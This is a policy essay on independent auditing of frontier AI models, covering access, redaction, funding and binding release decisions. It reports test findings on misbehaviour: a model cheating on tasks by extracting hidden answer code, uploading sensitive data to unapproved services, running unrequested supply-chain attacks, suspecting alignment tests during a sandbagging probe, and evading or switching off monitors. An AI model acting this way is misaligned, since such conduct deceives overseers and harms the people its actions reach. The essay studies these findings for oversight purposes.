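Most proposed remedies keep the weights on the developer's computers. In one version, the evaluator works remotely through an interface that allows white-box tests but not copying the model. This would prevent most simple theft, but Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal data would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. Someone therefore has to decide which requests are safe. If the developer decides alone, it can block a test it dislikes, so Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators who can settle such disputes quickly.

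Working on site gives the evaluator more freedom. The developer can provide a secure room and monitored computers, as some companies do when a potential buyer inspects their records. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long sent inspectors into nuclear facilities, so sensitive sites can admit outsiders without giving up control of their material. But the arrangement is expensive, and a developer that logs activity on the computers can see which problems the evaluator is looking for. The European Commission can have this logging switched off, but a private evaluator would have to negotiate for it.

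Neither method can make people forget what they have read. To address this, companies borrow the "clean team" from mergers, in which only a few people see a competitor's secrets and they stay out of decisions where those secrets would be useful. METR's embedded team at Anthropic works in roughly this way. The method would be stronger if team members also waited before examining a rival, but frontier evaluation is a small field. A one-year wait after each project would leave many of its best people idle or make them dependent on work for a single developer.

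Cryptographic methods could protect both the developer and the evaluator. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a program on data without showing the data to anyone. The developer could load its model, the evaluator could load its secret test questions, and each would see only the agreed results. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time, and that such methods must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

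Even a perfect enclave wouldn't show that the developer had supplied the right model. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare statistical fingerprints of the tested model with those of the one in public use.

When evaluators have limited expertise, developers can share their own fine-tuning code and provide an engineer to explain it, and a lead auditor can hire specialists in biology or computer security. The evaluator then depends on the developer's help, but it can check that the shared code works by first reproducing a result the developer has published.

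Together, these methods protect fairly well against theft of the model's weights. They offer less protection for ideas that an evaluator could remember, so a developer may have a good case for withholding a particular design secret. It has a much weaker case for refusing to let evaluators fine-tune the model or see a random sample of its logs.

### A government with permission but no right

A developer that permits access can usually withdraw that permission, whereas an evaluator with a right of access can go to a court or a regulator if the developer refuses. Government testing of frontier models has depended mostly on permission.

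Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and it had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

The American arrangement is similar. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memorandums they signed as not legally binding. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it had also reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

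Britain's permission to test models proved unreliable. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

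Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The public evidence doesn't establish a connection between the request and the missing Mythos 5.1 test, though some people have since linked them. Mythos 5.1 launched more than three weeks before the report.

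The restriction ended after 17 days. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had reason to be careful, because RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an American executive order, issued earlier in 2026, under which companies would voluntarily let the US government preview certain models before any other trusted partner sees them.

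The institute had done nothing to lose its access, and there is no public sign that OpenAI wanted to withdraw it. A third party intervened, and the institute had no legal basis to contest the request. A private evaluator could be in the same position if a government, an investor or a major customer objected to its work.

Outside evaluators have nevertheless done far more testing with developers' permission than under legal rights. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but accounts up to mid-October mention no model that it had evaluated under its new powers. The British institute has continued to publish results, and in December it reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to prepare. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack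 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The institute described its findings as a lower bound.

Cooperation probably explains much of this productivity. Engineers who want a test to succeed will explain a confusing error message, which engineers under a legal order may not do unless asked. A sensible law would allow voluntary work and give the evaluator a right of access for when cooperation ends.

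### Testing without an invitation

Some researchers test models without any agreement with the developer. They use ordinary accounts and look for ways around the safeguards, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. The developer could close their accounts or threaten to sue, even if the researchers only wanted to report a flaw.

A legal safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's own rules, not to punish people for their research if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided that those who use them follow established best practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone causes real damage and escapes responsibility by calling it research.

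The conditions for protecting researchers would need careful drafting. A researcher who finds that a model will write ransomware should be able to prove it to the developer without fear, but the protection shouldn't cover someone who publishes the ransomware or tests it on a hospital. Conditions that only a large organisation could meet would exclude many independent researchers. These researchers most need protection, because companies such as METR's partners already give invited evaluators written permission.

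A safe harbour would mainly help outsiders find flaws in products already on sale. It wouldn't give them access to unreleased models, fine-tuning or internal records, so finding no flaws would still support only the weakest conclusion that black-box testing allows.

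## Who decides what is published, and who pays

An evaluator with deep access can learn a great deal about a developer and still be unable to tell anyone. Its contract, or the law that requires its work, usually puts it in one of four positions:

- **Forbidden to publish:** the evaluator reports to the developer, and the public hears only what the developer chooses to disclose.
- **Allowed to publish with approval:** the evaluator writes a report, but the developer can stop it from coming out.
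- **Free to publish subject to redaction:** the developer can remove confidential passages but can't stop the report.
- **Obliged to report:** a law requires the evaluator to deliver its findings to someone, however unwelcome they are.

| Arrangement | Evaluator's position | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-4 and Claude pilots | Forbidden | None |
| OpenAI's 2025 contract terms for pre-release tests | Approval | None |
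| METR's March, May and October 2026 reviews at Anthropic | Approval | None |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Approval | None |
| METR's four-company pilot | Redaction | None |
| The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Redaction | None |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Redaction, in fixed categories | None |
| Apollo and METR at OpenAI | Redaction | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction, but forbidden for internal-only models | None |
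| Evaluators under the EU Code, before release | Depends on the contract | None for the evaluator |
| Experts appointed by the European Commission | Obliged | To the Commission |
| New York City bias auditors | Obliged | To the employer, which must post a summary |
| Digital Services Act auditors | Obliged | To the company, which must publish the report and send it to regulators |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Obliged | To the developer, which must publish a redacted copy |
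| California auditors, from 2029 | Obliged | To the audited company only |

Every duty in the table comes from a law, and only the Illinois Act imposes one on auditors that frontier developers must hire. That duty is narrow. An Illinois auditor who learns in March that a developer has switched off a safeguard must address it in the annual report, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to warn the state that week.

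### How approval works in a contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. A tester may use its work for research and academic publication, but must first submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval. Confidential information includes anything the tester discovers by using an unreleased OpenAI model. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester couldn't quote them to argue that they are too restrictive.

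Under one excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years, though trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The developer will probably have replaced the model several times in those two years.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that METR, Apollo and others have published reports after such reviews. A right to comment would be enough to catch factual errors, because most evaluators will correct a mistake once someone points it out. The power to withhold approval matters mainly when the developer and the evaluator still disagree after the developer has commented.

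### The negotiations over editorial control

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Anthropic and OpenAI then sought much more control than that would allow. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared leaks to rivals. One proposal would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

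The sources said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, a week before it announced its no-veto terms for METR's embedded team.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve full reports. It said it would redact confidential information but let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

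OpenAI's answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because a right to redact confidential information can be almost as strong as a veto if "confidential" is defined broadly. Under the 2025 definition, a developer could remove every result from an unreleased model and still let the evaluator publish the rest. Apollo's terms from November are better, since OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

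A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that crucial trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For instance, the amount of computing power behind a model would interest both competitors and anyone estimating how much more capable the model might be than the last one. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to publish that figure.

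### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September, while these terms were still open, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Reuters later counted more than 200. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who have an interest in good terms for evaluators. The letter sets five conditions:

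1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Developers must not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer admits more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks. The evaluators may say where they disagree with each other and with the developer's staff.
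3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and non-disclosure agreements are limited. Evaluators can speak directly to the developer's board. They can publish both findings and evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer can't punish an evaluator for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. This covers lawsuits, and it also requires funding that will continue after a critical report.
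5. **Employee-level access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant employees one to one. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is excepted.

The letter says these conditions should become standard and enforceable. Without common terms, a developer can offer each evaluator a different deal, which is one of the objections in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An evaluator that refuses weak terms may then lose its place to one that accepts them.

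### Where the companies' principles differ

OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. They rest on two definitions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, such as "this filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents". A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the developer is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and states the assumptions and remaining risks.

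OpenAI wants outsiders to examine safety cases, safeguards, critical incidents, and its tests for dangerous abilities and misalignment. It also wants them to check whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case, which none of its November agreements covers.

The Geek lists seven principles for third-party assessments: scope and safety claims agreed in advance, proportionate access, transparent methods, expert and independent assessors, confidentiality, practical recommendations, and responsible publication. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* gives a similar list. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

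The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, gave an older statement of the industry's position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a developer's results, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum presents its members' practices and does not claim to set standards.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI's principles | Frontier Model Forum |
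|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Equal to that of senior risk staff | Proportionate, within legal, security and trade-secret limits | The minimum information necessary |
| **Control of findings** | The evaluator | The assessor | Left open |
| **Redaction** | Only for critical interests of five listed kinds | For sensitive or confidential information | Left to future protocols |
| **Timing** | A time limit on redaction | Time for the developer to fix problems first | Left open |
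| **Funding** | Must survive a critical report | OpenAI offers payment that doesn't depend on results | An unsolved problem |

Despite the October dispute, the evaluators and OpenAI both want expert evaluators who publish their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Both also accept that a developer may protect some secrets.

The letter and the Frontier Model Forum's approach differ most on who has to justify access. Under the letter, an evaluator can see what a senior employee could see unless the developer justifies an exception, while under the Forum's approach the evaluator starts with little access and has to show why it needs more. Suppose an evaluator hears that one training run behaved oddly. A senior employee could look up the records, but an evaluator limited to the minimum necessary would have to argue for seeing them before it knew what they contained.

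They also disagree about redaction, but more over the threshold than the principle. The letter would let a developer remove a trade secret only to protect a *critical* interest, while OpenAI's wording covers confidential information in general. Neither statement, as described publicly, says who should decide when the two sides disagree.

The published summaries of OpenAI's principles contain nothing like the letter's demand for direct contact with a developer's board. With such contact, an evaluator could warn people who can overrule the chief executive and still reveal nothing outside the company, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to refuse it.

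### How a redaction rule could work

A good rule would start with categories written before the evaluator sees any evidence. "Training methods" is too broad because it could cover almost anything that explains a model's behaviour. "Details that would let a competitor reproduce a training method" is narrower, and an outsider could check whether a passage fits it.

For each redaction, the published report would state its category, roughly how much text is missing, and whether the missing text mattered to the conclusions. METR already judges redactions by similar criteria. It would also help to say whether the missing evidence made the evaluator more or less worried. Readers need to know this, and competitors can hardly exploit it.

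For example, Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, by telling the model that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison samples. OpenAI published both findings, but if it had kept the reasoning confidential, readers would have seen only that the model answered correctly.

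When the two sides can't agree, a neutral person should read the original and decide. American courts do something similar when someone sues a government agency for documents it has withheld. The agency usually has to list what it withheld and why, and a judge can read the documents in private.

Suppose an evaluator writes that 3 of 40 training exercises penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, so its chain of thought may not be trustworthy. The developer wants to cut the sentence because it reveals training details. The arbiter could let the evaluator write that "some exercises" did this, without giving the numbers or describing the exercises. This would show readers why the evaluator was worried while revealing very little to competitors.

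The arbiter would need to understand the technology, keep information strictly confidential and have no ties to either side, and few people meet all three requirements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, but the press accounts of its agreements mention no neutral arbiter.

A rule also needs a deadline, or a developer can hold up publication by replying slowly. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team dropped most of its exceptions partly because negotiating them with vendors was becoming unmanageable.

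From January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies 30 days to fix serious flaws that Claude finds in their software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If a company doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator. The published accounts of METR's embedded work mention no such deadline or coordinator.

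A software flaw usually has a fix, after which publishing the details does less harm, but a company can't recover a trade secret once it is published. An arbiter should therefore be able to extend the deadline for publishing a particular passage while the rest of the report comes out on time.

### When publishing would cause harm

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in detail. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, such as a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, clearly undesirable, useful to attackers in the near future, and fixable. Transluce classes most of the problems it studies separately, as behavioural flaws, such as conduct that makes a system unreliable. The policy also aims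 to protect Transluce's freedom to publish.

Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the time to repair the flaw, so it makes sense to require that the flaw be fixable. But the worst findings may have no fix. If thieves have copied a model's weights and an evaluator discovers that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer can't repair the stolen copies. Publishing the details would help attackers, but the authorities can't prepare for a danger they don't know about, so the evaluator should report the finding confidentially to a regulator.

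American securities law shows how such a duty can work. If the auditor of a listed company finds a likely illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and management doesn't deal with it properly, the auditor must report to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC itself within one more business day, whether or not it resigns.

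For AI, the law would have to override any non-disclosure agreement that prevented reporting, and name an agency whose staff could understand the report. The agency might still do nothing, but it could at least publish how many reports it received each year and how many remained unresolved. This would show inaction without disclosing the dangers reported.

A duty to report could also discourage developers from inviting evaluators. The Hugging Face investigators worried about this even though nobody had required them to report to a regulator. Financial auditors can have such a duty because a listed company can't avoid it by going without an audit. The duty would therefore work best where audits are compulsory, as they will be in Illinois.

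### Fees, credits and donations

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or credits for using its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the results, but an evaluator may still worry about its next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

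An auditor can also limit its fee to its costs. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of its assessments. It also says publicly when it considers its access insufficient, which gives readers some protection if a paying company has been unhelpful.

Computing credits affect what an evaluator can find, even though the evaluator can't spend them on anything else. In a British government test of hacking ability, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A developer that provides too few credits can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is. Even an evaluator that refuses all money may need these credits, because only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

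An evaluator funded by donations does not depend on its clients for money. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and by August 2026 donors had promised it far more. But an evaluator whose donors worry about AI may feel pressure to find something worrying. Donations are also an unreliable way to fund audits that a law requires every year. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and needs them for other work as well as audits.

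Private investors also fund evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August. But investors eventually expect customers, and some of the most likely customers are the companies being evaluated.

A levy would separate what a developer pays from what its evaluator earns. Every large developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay the evaluators. A developer would owe the same amount whatever the evaluators reported. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long term, which could include a levy. But a government that funds evaluations may not welcome a damaging report if it wants its companies to win a technological race.

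A levy does less good if developers still choose who receives the money. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom wants governments to license evaluators and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which includes a version of this idea. Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one. Having a public agency assign a qualified evaluator to each developer would prevent that.

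### Why clients can pay financial auditors

Listed companies pay their own auditors, and investors still rely on the results. Several rules make this possible.

Financial auditors give their conclusions as standard types of opinion. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are fair in all important respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they are misleading as a whole. If the company withholds important evidence, the auditor must say so and either qualify its opinion or refuse to give one. The SEC generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts with a qualified opinion, so the company has a strong reason to fix the problem before filing.

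In the United States, a committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor, which gives executives less chance to reward a friendly one. If the company dismisses its auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements between them, and the auditor states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. By contrast, a frontier AI developer can drop an evaluator without explanation.

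The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, and a levy on listed companies provides most of its funding. In 2023 its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The inspectors often pick risky audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still alarming for a profession with detailed standards and decades of practice.

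Congress passed that law after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a frank opinion would have put both fees at risk. The law barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. The evaluators' letter would apply a similar rule to firms such as Accenture.

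METR's reviews have some of the same features, including ratings for each claim and statements about missing evidence. But nobody outside METR has to act when it disagrees with a developer, and no public body is known to inspect the work of frontier evaluators. If an evaluator ran its tests badly and found nothing, the mistake might never be noticed.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that the payment system can corrupt audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system, in which each plant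 chose and paid its auditor. The researchers picked the other 233 at random and changed four things for them:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit, just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the difference can't be explained by the new system having better auditors.

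Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a moderate amount, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. In 2015 the state regulator adopted random assignment.

Because the researchers changed four things together, their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment. Bond ratings provide a narrower test. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared 797 bonds that both agencies had rated. Moody's ratings were higher on average until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose, and the gap disappeared. The timing fits a bias towards whoever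 pays, but this wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes at the time may have contributed.

An engineer can check whether a pollution auditor reported a chimney's emissions honestly by taking a second reading. AI evaluators have a harder job because no equivalent measurement shows whether a model is secretly disposed to deceive its developer. Many individual tests can be repeated, though. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication often reveals subtle mistakes, such as scoring errors, but warns that models don't give identical answers each time. A regulator could pay a second evaluator to repeat a random tenth of the first one's tests and publish any large differences.

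Random assignment would be harder to copy soon, because it needs a pool of qualified evaluators. If only three organisations can test a model for sabotage and one already works for the developer, only two are left to draw from. Even a draw between two would stop the developer from choosing the more lenient one.

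## How audit findings could bind a release decision

An evaluator can be independent, well funded and free to publish, and still watch a developer release a model that the evaluator has just found to be dangerous. What happens next depends on what the finding obliges the developer to do. From weakest to strongest, the main options are:

1. The evaluator gives advice, and the developer decides.
2. The developer's board must answer the findings in writing before the release.
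3. Work stops at a hold point until someone has resolved the findings.
4. A regulator can refuse the release or withdraw the model.

### From advice to refusal

Suppose an evaluator finds, two weeks before a launch, that a model switches off its own monitoring in 2% of long tasks. If the evaluator can only advise, the developer can fix the problem, dispute it or launch anyway. Almost all outside work on frontier models is advisory, including the UK institute's tests, METR's embedded team at Anthropic and the work of OpenAI's four assessors. OpenAI's description of outside evaluations as "additional evidence for claims" about abilities and safeguards fits this advisory role. Publishing the findings adds some pressure, but New York City's hiring law also relies on publicity, sets no failing score and has achieved little.

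The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only where regulations force someone to act on them, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. It criticises Apollo Research's published plan for reducing risk, which assumed that laws would require both outside audits and action on worrying results. Illinois will require outside audits in 2028, and so far only the EU comes close to requiring action on the results. The essay is right that non-binding advice is weak protection. But such advice did lead Anthropic to correct its risk reports, and a government that wants binding tests will need people who already know how to run them.

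Requiring the board to answer in writing wouldn't stop the launch either, but the board would have to state whether it accepted the 2% finding, what the company would do about it, and why the remaining risk was acceptable. A director who had signed that answer would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been told about the problem. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive full, unredacted audit reports, which would make it possible for them to give such an answer.

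No frontier developer has publicly accepted this duty for its releases. The Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty, but for the yearly audits of online platforms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage risk, and to report the results to the board. The Code lets the company choose who does this, so the board may hear only from the company's own staff.

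A hold point would stop a launch from going ahead until a designated inspector agrees. American nuclear builders have long used hold points during construction. Frontier developers have internal versions. In a typical one, described by the Frontier Model Forum, the developer tests whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and, if it has, must add safeguards and evaluate the risk again. But the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguards. None of the published agreements lets an outside evaluator hold a release.

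A useful hold point would have to specify how it ends. In the example, the hold might end when the evaluator repeats the long tasks and the model switches off its monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 of them. If that hasn't happened after 30 days, the board might be allowed to launch anyway, provided it publishes its reasons. Without a rule like this, the two sides would have to negotiate the end of the hold while customers waited.

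Drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new medicine. No Western regulator has that power over frontier models in general. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

### Three tests and three releases in 2026

| Model | Outside tester | Start of release | Public report of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | 26 June, to selected partners | 26 June |
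| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | 3 September, to selected organisations | 28 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 22 September | 22 September |

METR and the UK institute had access before each release, but the public learned nothing from them before launch day.

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long a skilled person would take) that a model completes half the time. The measurement failed because the model cheated so often. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.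 METR considered none of these numbers robust.

METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgment may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures because the independent measurement had failed.

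The finding gave OpenAI no clear reason to stop. R&D World reports that the company began a limited launch to "trusted partners" on the day METR published. A binding rule could have helped if it had covered failed measurements, for instance by requiring METR to build new tasks before OpenAI went beyond the limited launch. A rule that covered only pass and fail results would not have helped.

OpenAI had also found misbehaviour in its own tests, which used tasks drawn from its employees' real coding work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, in about one in 400 tasks the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI called the absolute rate low, but nobody outside the company had agreed beforehand what rate would be too high.

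METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 was narrower. METR (2026) could send requests to the model through an API for 10 business days, half the time the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

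On the same day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) stated that the company's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period. It added that external testing had produced findings "consistent with this determination". Both documents can be accurate, but someone reading the system card quickly could easily think outsiders had checked the determination. Six weeks after the launch, METR reported that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If METR had reached that view in September, nothing in the published terms would have required Anthropic to delay the launch.

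The UK institute's finding about GPT-6 Astra was the most alarming of the three. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software to reach the people who rely on it) against targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3% of runs.

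OpenAI had already put Astra in its highest risk category for hacking and limited access to the model's full abilities. The institute's result supports those limits. The result might also have justified a delay, because a filter against malicious users doesn't necessarily stop a model that attacks without instructions. The institute had no power to require a delay, and readers saw the figure 25 days after the release began.

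### Stopping voluntarily

A developer can stop a release without an outside rule requiring it. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The decision was costly, and it suggests that companies will sometimes hold back a model because of their test results.

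But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and remained free to change its mind. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra with an extra filter, outsiders might never have learned how close the decision was. They also can't tell whether a slightly better score would have been enough for release.

A company can remove a rule it made for itself. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

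A serious argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence to a careless one. But the old pledge was meant for exactly those times when pausing was expensive. A company can abandon a voluntary hold point in the same way, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

OpenAI held back a model when no known outside obligation required it to. Anthropic withdrew an obligation, which doesn't necessarily mean it released anything unsafe. Evaluators and the public can't count on a company to repeat a good decision or to keep a promise it can rewrite.

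### Claims that an evaluator can refute

An audit finding can be binding only if both sides know what it is about, and "Is this model safe?" is too vague a question. Apollo Research, whose embedded project at OpenAI examines specific safety claims, published its "Principles for Embedded Evaluations" on 30 September 2026. It summarises them as a framework for claim-based, publicly reported assessments. In such an assessment, the developer states what it believes about its models, and the evaluator looks for evidence that those beliefs are wrong.

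The project at OpenAI covers four claims, quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each could fail in a different way:

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training exercises that rewarded a model for evading its developer's controls |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | A realistic test in which the model sabotages its developer's work |
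| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's records |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model that carries out a hidden plan without the monitors noticing |

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors can't detect subversive reasoning, an empty incident file is weak evidence that no model has attempted subversion. An evaluator should therefore test the monitors first, or at least report the two results together.

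Apollo's agreement doesn't make a release depend on which claims survive. For that, OpenAI would have to state in advance which claims must survive for a particular release to go ahead. If the fourth claim failed, for example, that might prevent OpenAI from letting a new model change its own training code, even if the company could still offer customers a restricted version.

The rule would also have to cover claims that the evaluator can neither refute nor support. Suppose OpenAI withholds the records Apollo needs to check the third claim. The claim hasn't failed, but nobody has really tested it. If untested claims counted as passing, withholding evidence would be the easiest way to pass. It would be safer to treat them as failures in the release decision, and let the developer decide whether keeping the records secret is worth delaying the release.

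### What a clean or adverse result tells a developer

Even a well-designed audit misses some flaws and raises some false alarms. Suppose 10% of new models have a particular serious flaw. Suppose also that an audit detects the flaw in 60% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't.

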